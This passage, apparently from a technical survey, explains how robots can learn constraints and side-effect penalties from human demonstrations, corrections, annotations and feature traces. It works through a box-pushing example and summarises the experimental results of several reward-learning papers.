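| None | 69% | 25% | 6% | 2.87 |
| No wool | 0% | 82% | 18% | 1.70 |
| No wool, no doormat | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The robot forbids wool first because that rules out 69% of the expected routes, compared with 25% for the doormat. It can't forbid bare floor, because the owner walked on it. Each new constraint improves the fit by more than 0.1, the threshold Scobee and Sastry used in their main experiments, so the robot keeps both.

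Without a stopping rule, the best fit would come from forbidding everything that the demonstrations don't contain, and the robot could then only repeat what the owner did. Scobee and Sastry considered restricting the candidates to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising large sets of constraints, but searching every combination quickly becomes intractable. Adding one constraint at a time takes less computation, and after i rounds the chosen constraints are guaranteed to rule out at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints would rule out. This fraction is 75% for two rounds and never falls below about 63%.

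The procedure can still forbid the wrong thing. Suppose the owner doesn't mind a little dirt and always takes the doormat route. After forbidding wool, the robot predicts the doormat route with a probability of 82% and the clean route with 18%. Forbidding a hallway that only the clean route uses would raise the 82% to 100% and improve the fit by 0.20. This exceeds the threshold, so the robot forbids the hallway and rules out the only route that damages nothing. With β = 1, the improvement would be about 0.05 and the robot would not forbid the hallway. The result depends on β, which sets how reliably the robot assumes people choose short routes.

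### Tests with simulated and human walkers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. The agent had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and the method correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed some constraints, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations gave little evidence of a ban. Missing the ban does no harm on that task, but a robot that later had to travel the other way would break it.

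The model inferred more false constraints with a lower threshold or fewer demonstrations. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, it matched the observed behaviour closely even though many of its constraints were false, so a good fit is poor evidence that the robot has found the right constraints.

The other test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers mapped the recordings onto a grid of one-foot-square cells. They had already learned the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method found an obstacle in the middle of the space and marked enough of its cells to make the ones it missed unlikely to be visited. It also wrongly marked three free cells.

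These results depend on careful demonstrators. A single demonstration that breaks a constraint removes that constraint from the list of candidates, so an owner who touches the wool rug once in a hundred trips prevents the robot from learning to avoid wool. The probability formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes.

A constraint is also harsher than a penalty. If something blocks the clean route, the robot in the table has no valid plan, just as with a damage limit of 0. The designer could replace each constraint with a fixed penalty of 10, but then the robot couldn't tell the doormat from the wool, as with strict approval.

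### Learning constraints with a neural network

Checking candidates one by one is impractical when positions and speeds vary continuously. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) replace the list with a neural network ζ(s, a), which outputs a number near 1 for a permitted action and near 0 for a forbidden one. In their example, an agent trained in a simulator crosses the shorter of two bridges, but in the real world there is a lion on that bridge. An expert who knows about the lion crosses the longer one.

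Training alternates between the agent and the network:

1. The agent learns a policy that earns as much task reward as possible while staying almost entirely within the actions that the network permits.
2. The network compares the agent's trajectories with the demonstrations. It raises ζ for steps that are more common in the demonstrations, and lowers it for steps that are more common in the agent's trajectories.

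On the three routes, the agent would start with the direct route, and the network would lower ζ for wool. The agent would then switch to the doormat route until the network lowered ζ for the doormat too. Once the agent took the clean route, its steps would match the owner's and the updates would cancel out. An extra term in the objective pulls ζ towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

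This version doesn't need the transition function, because the agent learns from experience. Anwar and colleagues report that the learned constraints also work for agents with different bodies or rewards. The quantity 1 − ζ could serve as a penalty, but it measures how strongly the network classes an action as forbidden, not how bad the owner would consider that action.

Constraint learning can still be too cautious even when it prefers few constraints. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) observe that it typically forbids everything the expert did not do. To address this, they combine demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraints. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. In the house, an owner might take the box to the far side on Monday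 and a chair to the porch on Tuesday. The two trips cross different floors, and the robot has no reason to forbid any of them.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, score each action by combining expected task reward with an assessment of how safe the state is. They aim to avoid both needless detours and high-reward trajectories with unsafe steps.

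### When the robot doesn't know what people were trying to do

All of these methods depend on knowing what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper, explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so researchers generally assume that they know the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints. Assuming a known reward is reasonable when the owner demonstrates the robot's own task, but less reasonable for recordings of people going about their day, who may have different destinations and tastes.

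Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, drop the assumption. They describe each demonstrated policy by its expected feature totals, such as how much of the doormat it dirties and how much noise it makes, with later steps discounted. A policy is safe if certain weighted sums of these totals stay below fixed limits, but the robot knows neither the weights nor the limits. Even so, any mixture of two safe policies is also safe, because each of its weighted sums lies between those of the two policies.

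Suppose one safe demonstration dirties four cells of doormat and makes no noise, and another dirties none but makes six minutes of noise. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between them averages two dirty cells and three minutes of noise, which is also safe. The robot may use any policy whose average totals match those of some mixture of the demonstrations. This rules out a plan with one dirty cell and one minute of noise, even though it has less of both than the coin toss. The robot can't infer from the demonstrations that less is safer, because a limit could also require a minimum, as on a road where driving too slowly is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest set of policies the robot can be sure are safe, because for any policy outside it, some combination of rewards and constraints would make all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe.

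They also prove that there may be no single penalty function that explains all the demonstrations, even if the robot knows the reward for each one. Suppose the owner tolerates a soiled doormat on at most half of all trips, and crossing it saves three steps. Each step lowers the reward by 1 on ordinary deliveries and by 10 on urgent ones. In both cases the best permitted plan crosses the doormat on half of the trips. A robot that subtracts a doormat penalty from the reward would choose that mixture only if the two routes scored exactly the same, which requires a penalty of 3 on ordinary deliveries and 30 on urgent ones.

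On simulated 10-by-10 grids, the method always returned safe policies, while three methods that inferred rewards or a shared penalty did not. The pattern was the same in a driving simulator where the car had to cross a junction. The reward-inferring methods usually avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. They broke the constraints much more often when the researchers reused the learned penalty with a new reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. This suggests that a learned penalty can't simply be moved from one task to another.

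The safe method needed about 200 demonstrations before the car drove well, and computer programs generated all of them. When the safe set was small, the planner sometimes found no acceptable policy, and the car then stood still before the junction by default. Lindner and colleagues also assume that every demonstration is safe and that the robot already has suitable features.

### What demonstrations leave undetermined

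A demonstration reveals little about the size of a penalty. If the owner weighs steps against damage and takes the clean route, then their penalty must be at least 5 steps for the wool and at least 3 for the doormat. Penalties of 10 for the wool and 5 for the doormat fit this behaviour, but so do penalties of 6 and 600, so the robot can't tell which is worse. A demonstration of the doormat route is more informative, because it shows that the doormat penalty is at most 3 steps and that the wool penalty is at least 2 steps higher than the doormat penalty. An owner could therefore teach the robot more by blocking the clean route and then demonstrating the task.

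A demonstration that avoids a wool rug also doesn't show which property of the rug matters. The rug may also be the only red object in the house, or lie outside the room where a baby sleeps. A robot that infers the wrong reason will behave well until the owner buys a red doormat or moves the cot.

The owner may also have taken the long route for reasons unrelated to damage, such as liking the view or not knowing that the door on the direct route is unlocked. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models such cases by inferring a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. When false beliefs and biases are possible, a few observed actions often fit several sets of preferences, so the model assigns a probability to each explanation. A system learning a side-effect penalty this way would treat an unexplained detour as a reason to ask about it.

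Sometimes the robot can learn without watching anyone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have already arranged a house to suit themselves, so an intact vase in a busy room suggests that they have been walking around it. Their algorithm considers how a person could have acted before the robot arrived and looks for the reward that makes the present state most probable. In small simulated rooms, the robot learned not to break a vase. It also learned to use up batteries to keep a toy train running, although penalties on every change discouraged this. But it broke a vase far from the person's usual path, because that vase would have survived whether or not the person cared about it. The method assumes that the robot knows how the world works and is given hand-written features.

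### Asking about features the demonstrator neglected

People may also fail to demonstrate something they care about. Someone guiding a robot arm that is holding a cup of coffee has to keep the cup upright, avoid collisions and stay away from a laptop, and may attend to only some of these. If the cup passes at varying distances from the laptop, the robot can't tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was busy with the cup. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes that the robot detect features that demonstrations leave ambiguous in this way and ask about them.

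Most models of demonstrations use a single rationality coefficient for the whole demonstration. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

Φ₁(ξ) is the first feature's total and θ₁ is its weight, as with physical corrections. The new coefficient β₁ measures how carefully the person attended to that feature. Only the product β₁θ₁ affects the probability. If the product is close to zero, the person may not care about the feature (θ₁ near 0) or may not have attended to it (β₁ near 0), and more demonstrations of the same kind can't show which is true.

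The amount of variation helps the robot decide what to ask about. If four demonstrations pass the laptop at 12, 35, 20 and 41 centimetres, the variance is 178. If the cup's tilt is 2, 3, 2 and 3 degrees, the variance is about 0.3. These numbers have different units, so the robot needs to know what variance to expect for each feature. The method works as follows:

1. Simulated demonstrators perform the task many times, some attending to a given feature and some ignoring it. This gives two reference distributions of variance for each feature.
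2. The robot measures the variance of each feature in the person's demonstrations.
3. For every possible set of neglected features, it multiplies the probabilities of the observed variances by a prior probability for the set, and picks the set with the highest result.
4. It names those features in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that address them.
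5. It learns the feature weights from both batches. For the original demonstrations, it assigns a low β to the neglected features and a high β to the others. For the new ones, it does the reverse.

The last step stops the robot from concluding from the original demonstrations that laptops don't matter, or from the new ones that keeping the cup upright doesn't matter.

Variance is an imperfect signal. If the laptop is always at the far edge of the table, the cup's distance from it may vary little whether or not anyone is paying attention, so the two reference distributions would be similar. A person who always passes on the left out of habit would also produce low variance, and the robot would infer that they chose that distance carefully.

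### Simulations with a robot arm

Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. The reward had four features: distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table, and how upright the cup was. A simulated demonstrator gave 10 demonstrations that ignored one or two features, then up to five new ones that addressed whatever the robot asked about. The researchers then measured the true reward of the 20 test paths that the learned reward ranked highest.

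When the demonstrator had neglected one feature, the method beat two baselines that asked about random features, regardless of which feature was neglected. It also beat them when two features were neglected, by a margin that depended on the pair. Neglecting the height above the table did little damage to begin with, because paths that were good on the other three features also tended to be low. *Robots That Know What to Ask* reports that, in a simpler test on a 5-by-5 grid, the method matched an ideal version that was given the identity of the neglected feature.

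The simulated demonstrators followed the same model of attention that the robot used to interpret them, which favours the method. On the other hand, their new demonstrations ignored every feature the robot had not named, whereas real people would probably still give those features some attention.

### Twelve people and a real arm

The user study compared three ways for the robot to ask for demonstrations. The robot asked without guidance, first showed the path it would currently take, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Twelve people guided a Franka arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. Each person did two tasks in each condition, with three demonstrations per task. The neglected feature was distance from people in one task and distance from a laptop in the other.

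| Condition | Change in normalised reward | Workload score | Seconds per demonstration | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 17.3 | 2 |
| Robot shows its path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 14.6 | 5 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 16.6 | 5 |

The new demonstrations improved the learned reward on average only in the condition that named the feature. The difference from the other two conditions was statistically significant, but the improvement of 0.021 is only about 2% of the range between the best and worst test paths. Merker and colleagues had also expected the explanation to reduce mental effort and to be the most popular condition, but the results supported neither prediction. The differences in workload and duration could easily be due to chance.

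Most of the gain seems to come from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations equally, the change after an explanation fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. But a robot that has not named a feature has no good reason to use those weights, because it doesn't know what the person attended to. The explanation is useful largely because it lets the robot interpret the demonstrations that follow.

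The explanation also changed what people did. Participants reported emphasising the neglected feature in 23 of 24 tasks after an explanation, compared with 15 of 24 after watching the robot's path and 20 of 24 with no guidance. Watching the robot apparently led some people to the wrong diagnosis. Yet several participants liked having a concrete path to repair, and one said that knowing what confused the robot meant thinking harder about how to convey the answer. Naming a feature also had a drawback, since the other features varied more in those demonstrations, perhaps because people had stopped attending to them. An owner who concentrates on the laptop may carry the mug too close to somebody's face, and a robot that gave every part of the demonstration equal weight would learn from that as well.

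The study did not test whether the robot can find neglected features in real people's demonstrations, because the researchers chose the feature and the robot always named the right one. Participants also heard all four objectives at the start and again before each condition. An owner at home gets no such list and may not have thought about the laptop before the robot mentions it.

The robot can also only ask about features that somebody has already given it. When the table also held an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, Merker and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to select the relevant features from a list of eight. This kept the robot from wasting questions on the fork, and the method still did better than asking at random. But *Robots That Know What to Ask* shows that they instructed the model to reject any feature whose importance was unclear. Side effects often involve such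 features, so the filter could remove the doormat from the list before anyone could object.

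## Annotating states and teaching the agent new features

When a robot signals that it is unsure about a laptop, people can show it how to treat laptops. They can also give this kind of detail unprompted, by grading the damage an action does, marking where on a trip it happened, or naming the feature that made the action bad. But a robot that can't tell wool from floorboards can't follow the instruction "don't push it over wool" until someone teaches it that feature.

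### Adding a severity to an answer

*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* includes two feedback formats that capture how bad the damage is. In one, annotated approval, the person gives a severity for each action they reject. The agent records a penalty of 5 for the doormat and 10 for wool, so it can tell them apart, unlike an agent trained by strict approval.

In annotated corrections, the person also grades the action they interrupted. Suppose pushing forward would move the robot's box onto the doormat, pushing left would move it onto wool, and pushing right or back would keep it on bare floor. The robot starts to push forward, and the owner tells it to go right and grades the damage from pushing forward as mild.

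| Action | True penalty | Recorded after a plain correction | Recorded after an annotated correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Left | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Back | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The annotation gives the robot a label only for the action it was taking. The robot has to guess the labels for left and back, and it records both as severe. If going right takes too long, the robot will push over the doormat rather than take a harmless step back. The owner could prevent this by grading every action, but would then have to give several answers in a single state.

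### Marking good and bad stretches

In a critique, a format Cui and Niekum studied in 2018, the person looks at a whole trajectory and marks which segments were good and which were bad. A penalty model could then give each step its segment's label, so a few marks would label the entire trajectory.

The owner will often mark the boundaries slightly wrong. Suppose a ten-step trip crosses wool on steps 4 to 6, and the owner marks steps 3 to 7 as bad. The robot records a penalty of 10 for all three steps on wool, but also for two of the seven steps on bare floor. A forest that averages the penalties predicts 10 for wool and about 2.9 for bare floor, so it still ranks wool as worse. A classifier that takes the most common label for each surface predicts the correct penalties, 10 for wool and 0 for bare floor.

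This works because the trip includes plenty of bare floor outside the bad stretch. If a narrow strip of tile separates two rugs, the owner may include the tile in the bad stretch every time, and the robot will learn that tile is as bad as the rugs.

### Saying which features matter

A person who picks the better of two options doesn't tell the agent why. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added questions about features to such comparisons. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also ask about features and draw conclusions from those the person leaves out.

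Their main test is an imaginary mushroom hunt. Each mushroom has six features, such as colour, smell and weight, with three possible values each. The person sees two mushrooms and gives up to three kinds of answer:

- which mushroom is better
- which mushroom has the better colour, the better smell, and so on
- a description of the features that mattered to the choice.

The agent scores a mushroom by adding up the weighted scores of its features. Choices between whole mushrooms train the total, and choices between colours or smells train the scores for individual features. The person's description provides extra training data because the agent assumes that any feature they didn't mention had no effect on the choice. It can therefore swap that feature's values between the two mushrooms and keep the same answer.

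A robot could use this method to find out why a rug matters. Suppose the owner prefers that it push the box over grey floorboards rather than a red wool rug, and gives only the material as the reason. The robot swaps the colours and adds a second comparison, in which grey wool is worse than red floorboards. This gives it evidence that red is not the problem, which a demonstration that avoids the rug could not provide. If the owner leaves out five features, one answer can yield up to 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra comparisons.

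The extra comparisons will be wrong if the person forgot to mention something. Suppose the rug also lies next to a sleeping baby. The penalty is 10 for ruining the rug and 15 for waking the baby, but the owner mentions only the wool. The robot swaps the locations and records that pushing over floorboards beside the baby is better than pushing over wool elsewhere, although the true penalties are 15 for the first and 10 for the second. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values in the pair that the person saw, instead of assuming that a feature never matters.

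A sum of feature scores also can't represent some penalties, including the one in the box-pushing task. Neither crossing wool without the box nor pushing the box over bare floor does any damage, so wool and pushing must each have a penalty of 0. The total for pushing the box over wool is then 0 instead of 10. The designer would have to supply a combined feature, "pushing the box over wool". Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences can't be split by feature. A random forest can handle such combinations, but it would need a different way to learn from comparisons.

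In simulations with a perfectly reliable person, the agent that used all three kinds of answer learned an accurate reward from the fewest examples, and the agent that used only choices between whole mushrooms did worst. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. Peng and colleagues found a similar advantage over plain comparisons on a flight-booking task, using descriptions written by real people. The language model GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features.

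They then recruited 36 people online, in three groups of 12. The first group only compared mushrooms, the second also compared their features, and the third gave descriptions as well. Each person answered 30 queries. The agent again learned best from the format with descriptions, especially when few features mattered. But participants worked from reward functions that the researchers gave them, so the study tested whether people can communicate a preference they already know, whereas an owner may not have worked out why a stain bothers them.

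People who compared features without describing what mattered took longer than those who gave plain comparisons, and found the task harder. Those who also described what mattered did not differ significantly from the plain-comparison group on either measure. This is surprising because, according to the study, they did everything the group that only compared features did, and gave a description as well. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. But with only 12 people in each group, a moderate increase in effort could easily have gone undetected.

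### When the agent has no feature for the harm

Learning from any of these annotations depends on whether the agent can tell harmful states from harmless ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested what happens when it can't. In the box-pushing task, they removed the floor type from the agent's state, so the forest's only input was whether the robot was pushing the box. In the driving task, they removed the puddles and pedestrians, which left only the car's speed. Both agents became worse at avoiding damage.

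The labels now contradict each other. The owner rejects pushing the box over wool and approves pushing it over floorboards, but the forest receives the same input both times. Suppose wool covers 15% of the places the robot asks about, doormats cover 10%, and the owner strictly rejects both. The forest averages the answers and predicts a penalty of 2.5 for every push:

| Route | Pushes | Predicted penalty | True penalty |
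|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Second | 12 | 30 | 5 |
| Third | 15 | 37.5 | 0 |

The predicted penalty is proportional to the number of steps, so the route that ruins the rug gets the lower penalty, and no amount of slack will change the robot's choice. More answers from the same places would only make the estimate of 2.5 more precise. Severity labels would lower the average to 2 but leave the order of the routes unchanged. A classifier that takes the most common label would predict no damage anywhere.

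The car has a slightly different problem, because it can avoid all splashing by driving slowly everywhere. Driving through a cell costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. If three of the 20 cells on a route contain puddles, slowing down for them adds 3 to the cost. A car that can't detect puddles predicts the same penalty for every fast move, so with a slack of 3 it has no reason to slow down at the puddles rather than elsewhere. With a slack of 20 it can drive slowly the whole way, which prevents splashing but doubles the cost of the trip.

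The box-pushing robot still tracks its location, and the designer could add that as an input to the forest. The labels would no longer conflict, but the robot would have to learn about each cell separately. A 15 by 15 grid with four directions of movement has 900 combinations of cell and direction, and the owner could make many of the labels wrong by moving the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend changing the environment instead when nobody knows whether the agent's model is detailed enough. Rolling up the rug works even if the robot's model doesn't represent rugs.

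### Noticing that a feature is missing

If an agent has no feature for wool and treats every input as evidence about its existing features, it will draw a false conclusion from a correction about wool. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) propose that the robot also estimate how well its features can explain what the person does.

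Their measure is the rationality coefficient, β. Designers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the feature weights. After each demonstration or correction, the robot raises the probability of the combinations of weights and β that make the person's input likely. The estimate of β stays high if some set of weights explains the person's behaviour well, and falls if none does, because the person's choices then look random to the robot.

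For example, suppose a robot knows that the owner likes short trips, but has no feature for wool. It sees the owner make a five-step detour on one trip and take the direct route on another. If the robot assumes that the owner takes the shorter route 88% of the time, the probability of seeing both choices is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.11. If it assumes that the owner chooses by tossing a coin, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The coin toss fits better, so the estimate of β drops towards 0. With a feature for wool, the robot could explain both trips, because the owner made a detour only when a wool rug was in the way.

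Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, use a low β as a signal to ask for help. When someone pushes a robot arm, the robot calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. The estimate of β is inversely proportional to

(strength of the actual push)² − (strength of the gentlest push)²

Suppose a person pushes the arm down towards the table with a strength of 10, and the robot has no feature for height. If the gentlest push with the same effect on the known features has a strength of 2, the difference between the squared strengths is 100 − 4 = 96. Most of the person's effort had no effect on the known features, so it probably served some other purpose. If the gentlest push had a strength of 9.5, the difference would be only 9.75, and β would be about ten times as high. The robot updates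 its weights as usual if β is above a threshold, and otherwise asks the person to teach it a new feature.

A low β doesn't prove that a feature is missing, since a clumsy person pushing an awkward arm could also produce one. A high β can also mislead. If the wool rug is the only red object in the house and the robot has a feature for colour, it can explain every detour by assuming the owner dislikes red. The 2020 paper warns that a robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise in the person's input, and that this becomes more likely as the robot's set of possible explanations grows. Each input may fit some explanation, and it takes many varied inputs to show that no single explanation fits them all.

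A robot that learns penalties with a random forest could look for a similar warning sign. If its cross-validation errors stay high as it gets more labels, either its owner is inconsistent or the forest lacks a feature. Asking about the same rug twice would help tell these apart. If the owner gives the same answer both times, but different answers for states that look identical to the robot, they are probably responding to something the robot can't represent.

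### Teaching a feature with traces

Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, a person can teach it the feature using *feature traces*. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced these traces, which are paths along which the feature steadily weakens. To teach a robot arm about laptops, for example, a person starts with the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. This is easier than scoring individual states for the feature, because the robot would need many scores and people are unreliable at giving precise numbers.

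The robot learns the feature and then uses it:

1. The person gives several traces, ideally from different heights and in different directions.
2. For every pair of states in a trace, the robot records that the feature is stronger in the earlier state.
3. The robot also records that the feature is equally strong at the start of every trace, and equally weak at the end of every trace.
4. It trains a neural network, φ(s), whose output for each state agrees with these comparisons as closely as possible.
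5. It adds φ to its list of features with a weight of 0.
6. It goes back to the correction that it couldn't explain, uses it to update the weight, and plans a new path.

For the fourth step, the network's outputs give a probability that the feature is stronger in state s than in state s′:

P(s, s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

If s comes first in the trace and the network outputs 2 for s and 1 for s′, this probability is 0.73. If the outputs are swapped, it is 0.27. Training aims to raise the probability of the recorded order, and to bring the probability close to 0.5 for two starting states or two final states.

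A few traces yield many comparisons. In the 2022 paper's experiments, a trace had 31 states on average. Such a trace contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten of them give 4,650, plus 90 pairs of starting states or final states from different traces. But these comparisons overlap heavily, and repeating the same trace ten times would teach the robot little more than giving it once. If the feature can't fall steadily from its maximum to its minimum along one path, the person can say that a trace starts or ends partway, for example at 30% of the full range.

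Traces cover the harmful states that careful demonstrations leave out. For example, a trace that teaches the agent about wool starts in the middle of the rug. Recording it could cause the damage the owner wants to prevent, so they should use a clean box, or an empty cup when teaching a robot arm about laptops.

A trace teaches the robot what a feature is, but not whether it is good or bad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore classifies traces as purely supplementary, meaning that the robot needs another form of feedback to use the feature. For a side-effect penalty, the labels from earlier pushes may already provide that feedback. If the robot kept its sensor data from those pushes, it could calculate the new feature for each of them and retrain the forest on the old labels. The new feature would then distinguish the rejected pushes over wool from the approved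 pushes over floorboards, provided the sensors had recorded some difference between the two.

Traces suit gradual features better than abrupt ones. Bobu and colleagues warn that people may find it cumbersome to teach discontinuous features such as constraints. On a path from the middle of a rug to the floorboards, the material changes only once, at the edge. But in the training comparisons the feature weakens at every step, so the robot would probably learn something closer to "distance from the middle of the rug". It might then underestimate the damage at the edge and avoid harmless floor nearby.

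### How many traces a feature takes

Bobu and colleagues first tested traces from an expert who knew how the algorithm worked. The expert taught a real robot arm six features, including its height above the table, its distance from a laptop, whether it held a cup upright, and its distance from a person, which mattered more in front of the person than to the side. The researchers compared each learned feature with the correct one at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

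Four traces were enough for the network to learn the height and laptop features. The hardest feature had a high value above either of two objects and a somewhat lower value between them. After ten traces, the network had learned only its general shape. The network also had trouble learning from positions and orientations together, because it picked up accidental correlations between them, so the reported results use one or the other. The researchers assumed that the robot knew where every object was and left learning from camera images for future work.

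The next experiment tested whether the new feature improved the reward. The robot already knew two features and had to learn a third from traces. The baseline was a neural network that learned the reward directly from demonstrations. The robot got closer to the correct reward on all three tasks, whatever the amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained about twice as many states as the traces.

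Teaching the reward from scratch takes more work. For a reward with three features, the expert gave up to 30 traces and three demonstrations, while the rival method used 30 demonstrations. The traces gave better results when two or three features mattered. When only height above the table mattered, the rival method also learned a good reward once it had enough demonstrations.

### Twelve novice teachers

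Bobu and colleagues also tested traces with 12 people who did not know the method. Because of the pandemic, participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of guiding a real one. Each person watched an instruction video, then practised by giving ten traces for one feature and seeing the result. They then gave ten traces for each of three more features.

The features novices taught were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference between novices and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), though the researchers caution that this does not make the two equally good. Participants generally found it easy to think of traces and believed they had taught the robot well. The evidence that teaching took little effort was weaker, and several participants attributed the effort to using a mouse. Guiding a real arm might be easier, but the study did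 not test this.

People also seem to have some idea of how well they taught. Participants who did better than average on all three features were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results. A robot could therefore ask how confident a person is before relying on a new feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest another check: the robot shows people the learned feature, or examples of the behaviour it produces, and lets them reject it.

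Such a check could be important because errors build up when a robot combines several features. When the robot was missing only one feature, learning it from novices still led to a better reward than learning from expert demonstrations. When the robot had to build the whole reward from three features taught by novices, this approach had no reliable advantage. The setup gave the demonstrations an edge, since they came from an expert using the real arm. Still, an owner who teaches a robot about wool, puddles and sleeping babies may do no better than one who just demonstrates the task.

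The study also made one part of teaching the robot easier than it would be at home, because the researchers described each feature to the participants, all of whom had technical backgrounds. An owner who has just pushed the robot away from a rug would have to work out what they objected to and how to express it as a path. That is fairly simple for distance from a laptop, but Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

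### Features from a language model

A language model can suggest features without any traces. *Robots That Know What to Ask* notes that recent models make it easy to extract relevant features from a task description. But the description may omit the features a side-effect penalty needs. For example, "Take the box to the far side of the house" doesn't mention wool or a sleeping baby, although a model might guess that floors can get dirty.

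The robot also needs more than a feature's name to measure it. If a model suggests "type of floor", the robot still has to recognise wool from its sensor readings. Peng and colleagues face the same problem with people's descriptions. They assume that the agent can match each feature a person mentions to the right one in its own representation, and acknowledge that this is hard in practice. If the owner says "wool" and the robot has no matching feature, it could treat the unmatched word as a sign that a feature is missing and ask for traces that start on the rug.

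## Modelling how reliable each kind of feedback is

A robot with the right features can still learn the wrong penalty from incorrect feedback. The random forests in the side-effect experiments treat every label as correct, so a rushed demonstration counts as much as a severity label the owner considered carefully. A probabilistic model can instead treat each answer as evidence and give less weight to the feedback formats in which people make more mistakes.

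### Each answer as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one model for all kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, each standing for some robot behaviour. In a comparison, the options are the two routes shown. In a demonstration, they are all the routes the person could have taken. Switching the robot off stands for whatever it had done so far, followed by standing still.

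The person tends to pick options with a high reward, but sometimes makes a mistake. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β × reward of c) / Σ exp(β × reward of each option)

Scobee and Sastry apply the same formula to demonstrated routes, where β is again the rationality coefficient and 0 means random choice. Jeon and colleagues derive this formula, known as Boltzmann rationality, as the model that assumes the least (formally, has maximum entropy) about a person whose choices are, on average, close enough to the best. If β is infinite, each answer becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as all the others.

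Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use the same model with a few changes. Writing r for reward, the probabilities for four formats are:

- **Comparison.** The person prefers route A to route B with probability e^(βr(A)) / (e^(βr(A)) + e^(βr(B))).
- **Demonstration.** The person shows route ξ with probability e^(βr(ξ)) / Σ e^(βr), summed over all possible routes. Nobody can choose a whole route in advance if actions have uncertain results, so Ghosal and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the separate actions, e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, b)). The sum covers every action b in that state, and Q allows for the randomness of the person's later choices.
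- **Emergency stop.** The person stops the robot with probability e^(βr(stopped)) / (e^(βr(stopped)) + e^(βr(continued))). Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person sees the planned route and chooses when to stop it, so stopping after t steps has probability e^(βr(first t steps)) / Σ e^(βr(first k steps)), summed over every possible stopping time k.
- **Approval.** The person says yes with probability e^(βr(robot's route)) / (e^(βr(robot's route)) + e^(βr(expected route))). The expected route is the one they thought the robot would take.

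Suppose the robot knows that wool has a penalty of 10 but isn't sure whether the doormat has a penalty of 5 (the truth) or 0. The owner weighs steps and damage equally, so the direct route costs 20, the clean route costs 15, and the doormat route costs either 17 or 12. The reward is minus the cost. If the owner stops the robot at the doormat, the undelivered box makes the total cost 16. With β = 0.5, the owner gives each answer with these probabilities:

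| Answer | If the doormat's penalty is 5 | If it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the clean route to the doormat route | 73% | 18% |
| Demonstrates the clean route | 69% | 18% |
| Stops the robot at the edge of the doormat | 62% | 12% |
| Rejects the doormat route, having expected the clean one | 73% | 18% |

This way of reading approval also helps the robot interpret praise for a partial improvement. Suppose the owner expected the robot to ruin the rug again, and says yes when it takes the doormat route instead. The owner would say yes 82% of the time if the doormat's penalty is 5 and 98% if it is 0, so the yes only lowers the probability that the doormat matters from 50% to 45%. But the robot has to know what the owner expected.

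### Combining answers

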